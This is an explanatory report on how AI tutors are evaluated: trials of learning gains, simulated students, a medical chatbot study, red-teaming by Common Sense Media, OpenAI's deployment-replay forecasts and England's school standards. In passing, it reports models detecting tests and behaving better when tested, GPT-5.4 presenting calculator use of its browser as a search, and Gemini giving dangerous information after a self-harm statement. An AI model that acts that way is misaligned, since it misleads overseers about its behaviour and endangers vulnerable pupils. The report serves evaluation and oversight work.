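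Many of the pooled studies could not show whether AI had helped anyone learn. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another measured whether chatting with a bot made students feel less anxious. Lawson and colleagues found that others counted work done with ChatGPT as learning.

Pooling more studies does not remove a bias that they share. If 50 small trials each had a true effect of 0.10 SD and were published only because their results were statistically significant, their average would still be about 0.48 SD, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. O'Neill found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education invited research on its benefits, which discourages researchers from submitting null results. The studies also tend to be short, and a novelty effect would inflate all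 their results.

Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, objects to the question. She compares it to asking whether mathematics education works, when the answer depends on how the teacher teaches. An average that combines a tutor built for one physics course with open access to a chatbot describes neither.

The faults in these papers do not show that AI tutors fail. Contractor and Reyes calculated a more believable average effect of 0.19 SD from 14 randomised studies with unassisted tests. O'Neill pooled 44 well-designed experiments and found a much less favourable result than the published meta-analyses did.

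Stanford researchers keep a repository of research on AI in schools, which held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, AI Hub for Education, 2026) reports that only 52 of them, about 3 per cent, could test cause and effect. The previous review, published in March, had 20 such papers, none of them on students using AI in American schools. The 32 added since then include five.

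The March review by the AI Hub for Education found that students often did better while they had AI, but that the gains could weaken or disappear when they were tested without it. By November, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), studies had found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

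### Why a large trial can understate the benefit

Defenders of AI tutors can accept all of this and still argue that large trials understate the benefit, because the comparison schools usually have technology too. Suppose a tutor adds 0.20 SD compared with no software, and 70 per cent of the comparison pupils already use something just as good. The measured effect will be 0.06 SD, far less than pupils would lose if all the software disappeared. In most of the Tennessee schools, the comparison grades also used practice software. The problem will grow, because researchers can't stop comparison pupils from using a free chatbot at home.

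Large trials are also imprecise. The average trial in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis could reliably detect only effects of 0.21 SD or more, and just nine of the 141 had a good chance of detecting the average effect of 0.06 SD. They judged 40 per cent of the trials uninformative, meaning the data fitted a useful effect and no effect about equally well. Headlines often report such trials as failures. Detecting an effect of 0.04 SD would take nearly 20,000 pupils, even if researchers assigned them individually.

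First-year problems can also hide a benefit that appears in the second year if schools fix them. In RAND's trial of Cognitive Tutor, the effect in high schools rose from about zero in the first year to 0.20 SD in the second. The evidence from tutoring is less encouraging. American districts blamed staffing and attendance for weak results in 2021–22, but the results were similar a year later. Third-year evaluations found small gains from the British programme and no significant gains from a state-wide one in Victoria, Australia.

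The objection that applies most to AI is that the tutor changes while researchers are studying it, which Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) call "intervention drift" in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*. The Turkish trial tested the 2023 version of GPT-4, and schools now have a different version of Khanmigo from the one that Tennessee pupils mostly ignored. A trial's result can therefore be correct but describe a product that no longer exists. Harrison and colleagues add that the interface and the model change quickly, while the teaching idea behind them, such as practice with feedback, changes slowly. This means an old trial can still be a fair test of the idea, but it is a poor guide to anything that depended on the model's ability, such as how often it misread a student's answer.

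### Medly and short trials run by teachers

Harrison and colleagues propose running short randomised trials in ordinary classes and repeating them as the product changes. The first trial gives a provisional result, and later ones test whether it holds for other pupils and newer versions. Researchers then look at the spread of effects across the trials. A website handles the random assignment and the statistics, so teachers don't need research training.

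Teachers ran 39 small trials of Medly, an AI tutor that sets questions for GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16, and marks written answers against the exam boards' criteria. In each trial, pupils aged 13 to 15 revised one biology, chemistry or physics topic they had already studied. A website randomly assigned each pupil to revise with Medly or with any other resource. Both groups were meant to revise for 30 minutes a week for four weeks.

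The final test had five questions worth 35 marks. After adjustment for a test at the start, pupils with Medly averaged 13.95 marks and comparison pupils averaged 11.39. The effect was 0.33 SD (range 0.18 to 0.48) and was positive in all three subjects. The result is more impressive because some comparison pupils had used established revision sites such as Tassomai and Sparx Science.

The Medly trial still used a local test taken straight after revision. Two hours with Medly raised scores by about 0.16 SD an hour, some twenty times the hourly gain in Tennessee, but a general science exam would show far less of this gain. An AI marked the answers and the class teacher checked them. The trial had no independent marker who was unaware of which pupils had used Medly.

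Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 285 did not take the second. The loss was 33.2 per cent in the comparison group and 27.7 per cent in the Medly group. If Medly pupils' scores followed a normal distribution, dropping the best scorers from the Medly group until the two loss rates matched, as De Simone and colleagues did in Nigeria, would cut the effect to roughly 0.18 SD. This adjustment is pessimistic, and an effect of that size would still be worthwhile.

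Medly paid for the evaluation, and Wolf and colleagues found larger effects in studies that developers paid for. The evaluators were still more cautious than many, calling the result preliminary and not attributing the larger effects among heavy users to using Medly more. Eedi's publicity did attribute larger effects to heavier use, based on similar figures from the same research organisation.

Repeating the trial would show whether the gain was luck and whether a new version of Medly does better. But if every repeat lasts four weeks, uses a test matched to the topic and relies on the company's funding, the pooled result will have the same weakness as the meta-analyses of ChatGPT. The company could also stop publishing when a version does badly, unless someone registers every trial before it starts. Some repeats would need to run for a year and end with pupils' actual GCSE results, so they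 would take as long as the conventional trials the method is meant to outpace.

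## Safety and quality tests compared with behaviour in real use

The trials described so far measured whether students learn more with a tool. Developers also test AI tutors and classroom assistants before release, to check that they answer correctly, teach sensibly and behave safely when a student is upset or trying to misuse them. Most of these tests involve no students, so a good result may not hold once students use the product.

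Developers rely mainly on four kinds of test, and each makes assumptions about the user.

| Test | What the testers do | What it takes for granted about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Ask the model questions with known answers and count the correct replies | Asks clear, complete questions and understands the replies |
| Expert ratings | Have teachers score or compare sample conversations | Behaves like the student in the sample and learns from what experts like |
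| Attempts to provoke harmful replies ("red-teaming") | Ask for dangerous or unsuitable content, often using tricks | Reveals a harmful aim within a few messages, using tricks the testers have thought of |
| Simulated students | Have a second language model play the student | Pays attention, writes clearly and wants to learn |

Many pupils do not behave as quality tests assume. In Tennessee, for example, nearly a tenth of the messages to Khanmigo were off-task. Red-teaming does allow for users who want to get round a tool's restrictions, but its testers mostly look for dangerous content, while a pupil is more likely to want the answer to an exercise.

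Testing an AI tutor on a set of questions can miss important harms. In the Turkish trial, such a test would have shown that GPT-4 gave many wrong answers, but not that students would copy them.

Tests of teaching skill, too, may not predict how models perform in real use. AI-for-Education.org's benchmark scores models on exams about how to teach. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the top models on that benchmark had difficulty interpreting real classroom dialogue. The paper adds that a Google evaluation of five AI systems for learning recorded which ones expert tutors preferred but did not measure what students learned. Expert approval was also a poor guide to learning at Eedi, where tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no editing, but a later trial of AI tutoring found no gain on a standardised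 test.

### Simulated students and real ones

Simulated students cost very little and can hold thousands of conversations overnight, so developers use them to train AI tutors as well as test them. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, checked how closely simulated students resemble real pupils. They used about 1,900 chats from Eedi in which human tutors helped pupils with a mathematics question. For each message a pupil had written, they had a language model write its own version from the conversation up to that point, then compared the two.

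When researchers simply told GPT-4.1 to behave like a student, its messages matched the type of the real pupil's (such as an answer or a request for help) only half the time. When the real pupil made a mistake, the simulated one made the same mistake about 2 per cent of the time and mostly gave correct answers. Simulated pupils also wrote too much, averaging 11 words a message against four for real pupils, even when they had a real conversation to imitate. When one tutor suggested entering an answer, the real pupil wrote "yes" and a simulated one wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

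Smaller models did better after training on the real chats. They matched the type of message up to 68 per cent of the time and sounded more like pupils, but they still reproduced the pupil's mistake at most 8 per cent of the time. Even an excellent simulation would score well below 100 per cent on these measures, because nobody can predict exactly what a particular child will type next. But the models that only had instructions also got the overall mix of messages wrong, giving too many correct answers and going off-topic too rarely.

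Much of a tutor's work is finding out why an answer is wrong, so an AI tutor tested on simulated students who seldom make real mistakes can score well without doing the hardest part of the job. *StudentSim* (2026), a paper on training simulated students, summarises research in which instructors also found them overly attentive and emotionally flat.

Other studies are more favourable to simulated students. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), experts chose between three replies to the same tutor message, one from a real student and two from simulations. They picked the new simulated student's reply 41.7 per cent of the time and the real student's 42.1 per cent. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system whose simulated answers to test questions correlated with real data at 0.72,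 which is useful for spotting badly written questions.

These results do not conflict with those of Scarlatos and colleagues, because the two concern different uses of simulated students. A simulated student can write a convincing sentence without getting stuck where a real student would. Another review, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), notes more generally that a simulation valid for one purpose may not be valid for another.

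The most useful check for a school would be to score several AI tutors with simulated students and then measure how much real pupils learned from the same tutors, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. *StudentSim* also leaves it to future studies with real students to test how closely its simulations match what an individual does after getting help. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend testing any AI teaching tool on real students in a randomised comparison before releasing it widely.

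### The public and the medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in medicine, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a persistent headache, to imagine as their own. Participants chose a course of action, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed the right answers beforehand.

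The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
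|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people without one, and they were worse at naming the condition. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot, which implies that nearly half of that group named one.

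In the transcripts of conversations with people, the three models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 per cent of the time. One reason was that users left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the details the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

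People also dropped some correct suggestions when they chose their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 39 per cent were correct, so they were barely able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

Neither of the usual tests, exam questions and simulated patients, predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right. Simulated patients did better than real people on average and varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten runs or none. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one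 scenario than on another, real people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated, so the simulation could not identify which scenarios would cause trouble.

The study tested models from 2024, and today's are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether they would help people more. The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25 each, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or less carefully. The comparison between simulated patients and human participants is also imprecise because it covers only ten scenarios.

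Unlike these chatbots, the AI tutors in Turkey and at Eedi already had the question and its solution, so pupils did not have to describe the problem. But a tutor still has to find out what the pupil is thinking, and the pupil still has to use a correct explanation. Many people in the medical study failed at that second step, even though they were adults answering questions about everyday illnesses.

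### Safeguards in long conversations

A test that sends one message and grades one reply cannot detect a problem that appears only in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), written after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

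In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an update had cut responses falling short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company put the new model's reliability in longer conversations at over 95 per cent.

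OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now also keeps short, temporary notes about serious warning signs, so that a later chat can take account of an earlier one. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others.

A rate above 95 per cent cannot rise by half, so the 2026 tests must have been harder than the earlier ones or have counted something different. OpenAI did not give the starting rate for the 50 per cent improvement, which could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. The 2026 tests also used simulated conversations about high-risk situations. OpenAI built its 2025 mental health tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the error rates "are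 not representative of average production traffic". Hard cases are suited to finding faults and checking repairs, but a school cannot use the scores to estimate how often the safeguards would fail with its own pupils.

### Testers who pose as pupils

Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews media and technology for families, tests products from outside the companies that make them. Its researchers pose as a range of teenagers, from curious to vulnerable to provocative, and draw on expert advice, benchmarks and text from teenagers' own use of AI. They can continue their conversations with the products for as long as they like.

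Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Google's Gemini for schools as high risk. The testers found that Gemini could spot clear signs of a crisis in a brief chat but could miss signs scattered across a longer one. It sometimes withdrew an appropriate concern as soon as the tester insisted nothing was wrong. After one tester made a statement about self-harm, Gemini responded well, then gave dangerous information in the next exchange.

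The assessment also found faults unrelated to crises. Gemini gave the same answers to all pupils marked as under 18, and its replies averaged an eleventh-grade reading level, suitable for a sixteen-year-old. Its strengths included good privacy protection and general accuracy in mathematics and basic science, and it did not pose as a friend. It also ended some conversations it classified as unsafe, which limits the damage when safeguards weaken.

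Common Sense Media published examples of these failures without estimating how often they happen. Its testers found that Gemini's Guided Learning mode would write whole essays and complete worksheets on request, and that pupils could switch it off at any time. In the Sierra Leone trial, Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2 per cent of its replies. The testers showed what a pupil could get the tool to do, while the trial recorded what pupils did in supervised lessons with the mode locked on. A school that lets pupils use Gemini at home will probably see something in between, but neither source shows how often those pupils would get direct solutions.

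In an earlier assessment, in August 2025, Common Sense Media rated four AI assistants for teachers (Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool) a moderate risk overall. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the testers submitted the same request for a plan to help a struggling pupil 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans. The plans for pupils with Black-sounding names were more punitive.

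### What tests before release do well

The experiment with names is a good argument for testing before release, because teachers would be unlikely to notice the fault in normal use. A teacher asks for one plan for one pupil and has nothing to compare it with. The pattern is visible only across many plans that differ in nothing but the pupil's name.

Tests also catch ordinary mistakes before pupils see them. In one study that Vanacore and colleagues describe, experts reviewed mathematics hints written by GPT-3.5, an early model, and rejected 25 to 47 per cent of them, depending on the topic. In another, GPT-4 checked its own hints and identified 14 per cent as inaccurate or unsuitable for the pupils' grade, and human reviewers found no further errors.

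Rare failures are the hardest to find in a trial. Suppose a tutor gives a dangerous reply to one message in 200,000. The pupils whose messages Oreopoulos and Low analysed in Tennessee sent about 94,500 in a year, and the failure would have a 62 per cent chance of never occurring in a trial with that many messages. If a million pupils wrote at the same rate, it would happen about 840 times a year. Testers who try to provoke the failure may find it in an afternoon.

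It would also be wrong to wait for a suicidal fourteen-year-old to use a chatbot in order to learn how it responds. A tester playing that part puts no child at risk. Bean and colleagues used invented scenarios for the same reason. They suggest that developers move on to more realistic conditions only once their products do well in experiments like theirs.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI has tried to make tests before release more like real use. The team takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a message from the user and has the new model write the next reply. Another model counts the bad replies, and the team uses their rate as a forecast. After release, the team compares the forecast with the rate in real conversations.

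This avoids several of the assumptions in the table because the messages come from real people, with their spelling mistakes, missing details and odd requests. It also reduces the problem that models can often detect tests and may behave better as a result. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and almost all of the traditional tests.

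The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. It forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour for GPT-5.4 and fixed those forecasts before looking at the real figures, though GPT-5.4 was already in use. Across all forecasts, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as about 7 or 15. Where a rate changed substantially from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

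Overall, the method's forecasts were about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The method did better mainly where rates had changed a lot, which is when a forecast is most valuable. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and it did so 21 times as often as the method had forecast. The team traced most of the method's largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, such as how tools behaved, and thinks it can fix many of them.

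The results provide little evidence about schools so far. The team left out conversations from business accounts and from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and many AI tutors are products of this kind. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it cannot show how a pupil would react to a new tutor over a term. OpenAI warns that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and the company still uses red-teaming for rare dangers.

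A company that runs a tutor could apply the same method to its own pupils' conversations, but outsiders usually cannot because those conversations are private. When OpenAI tried its method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method was still accurate enough to be useful, but a public collection of adults' chats would be a poor substitute for children's conversations with a mathematics tutor.

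### England's standards for AI in schools

The English government has published standards for AI products in schools. The first version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), set out the expected results without prescribing how to achieve them. More than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions before the revision, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides on the standards.

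The Department for Education's revised standards, *Generative AI* (2026), address many of the faults described above. Under these standards, filters should work throughout a conversation, and products should resist attempts to get round them. Developers should test with a realistic range of users, including children, and test each new version before release. Products should also log what pupils write and alert staff to possible signs of harm. Common Sense Media found that American teachers using Gemini could do little to monitor conversations or get such alerts, although administrators could look up transcripts.

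Some of the standards concern learning as well as safety. Under them, a tutor should start with hints, ask pupils to attempt a step and show a full solution only after a genuine try. Pupils should meet some obstacle, or need a teacher's approval, before they switch to a mode that gives answers more freely. Judging by Common Sense Media's findings, Guided Learning seems to fall short of this standard. Even a product that met it might not teach pupils anything extra, as the hint version in Turkey showed.

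The standards call for "sufficient" testing but do not specify how many pupils should take part, how long the test conversations should be or what failure rate is acceptable. A supplier could run a few short chats and believe it had complied. The Department is working with the University of Oxford to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice.

The most useful requirement may be the one on monitoring, under which products should regularly report to teachers how often pupils ask the tool to do their thinking for them, how much of that help it gives and how long each pupil uses it. A supplier that did this would have both its pre-release test results and a record of real use. The section on testing does not ask suppliers to compare the two or publish the comparison. They could do so without revealing any child's messages by publishing only overall rates, as OpenAI did. A comparison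 for even one widely used tutor would give schools their first direct evidence of how far to trust the tests.
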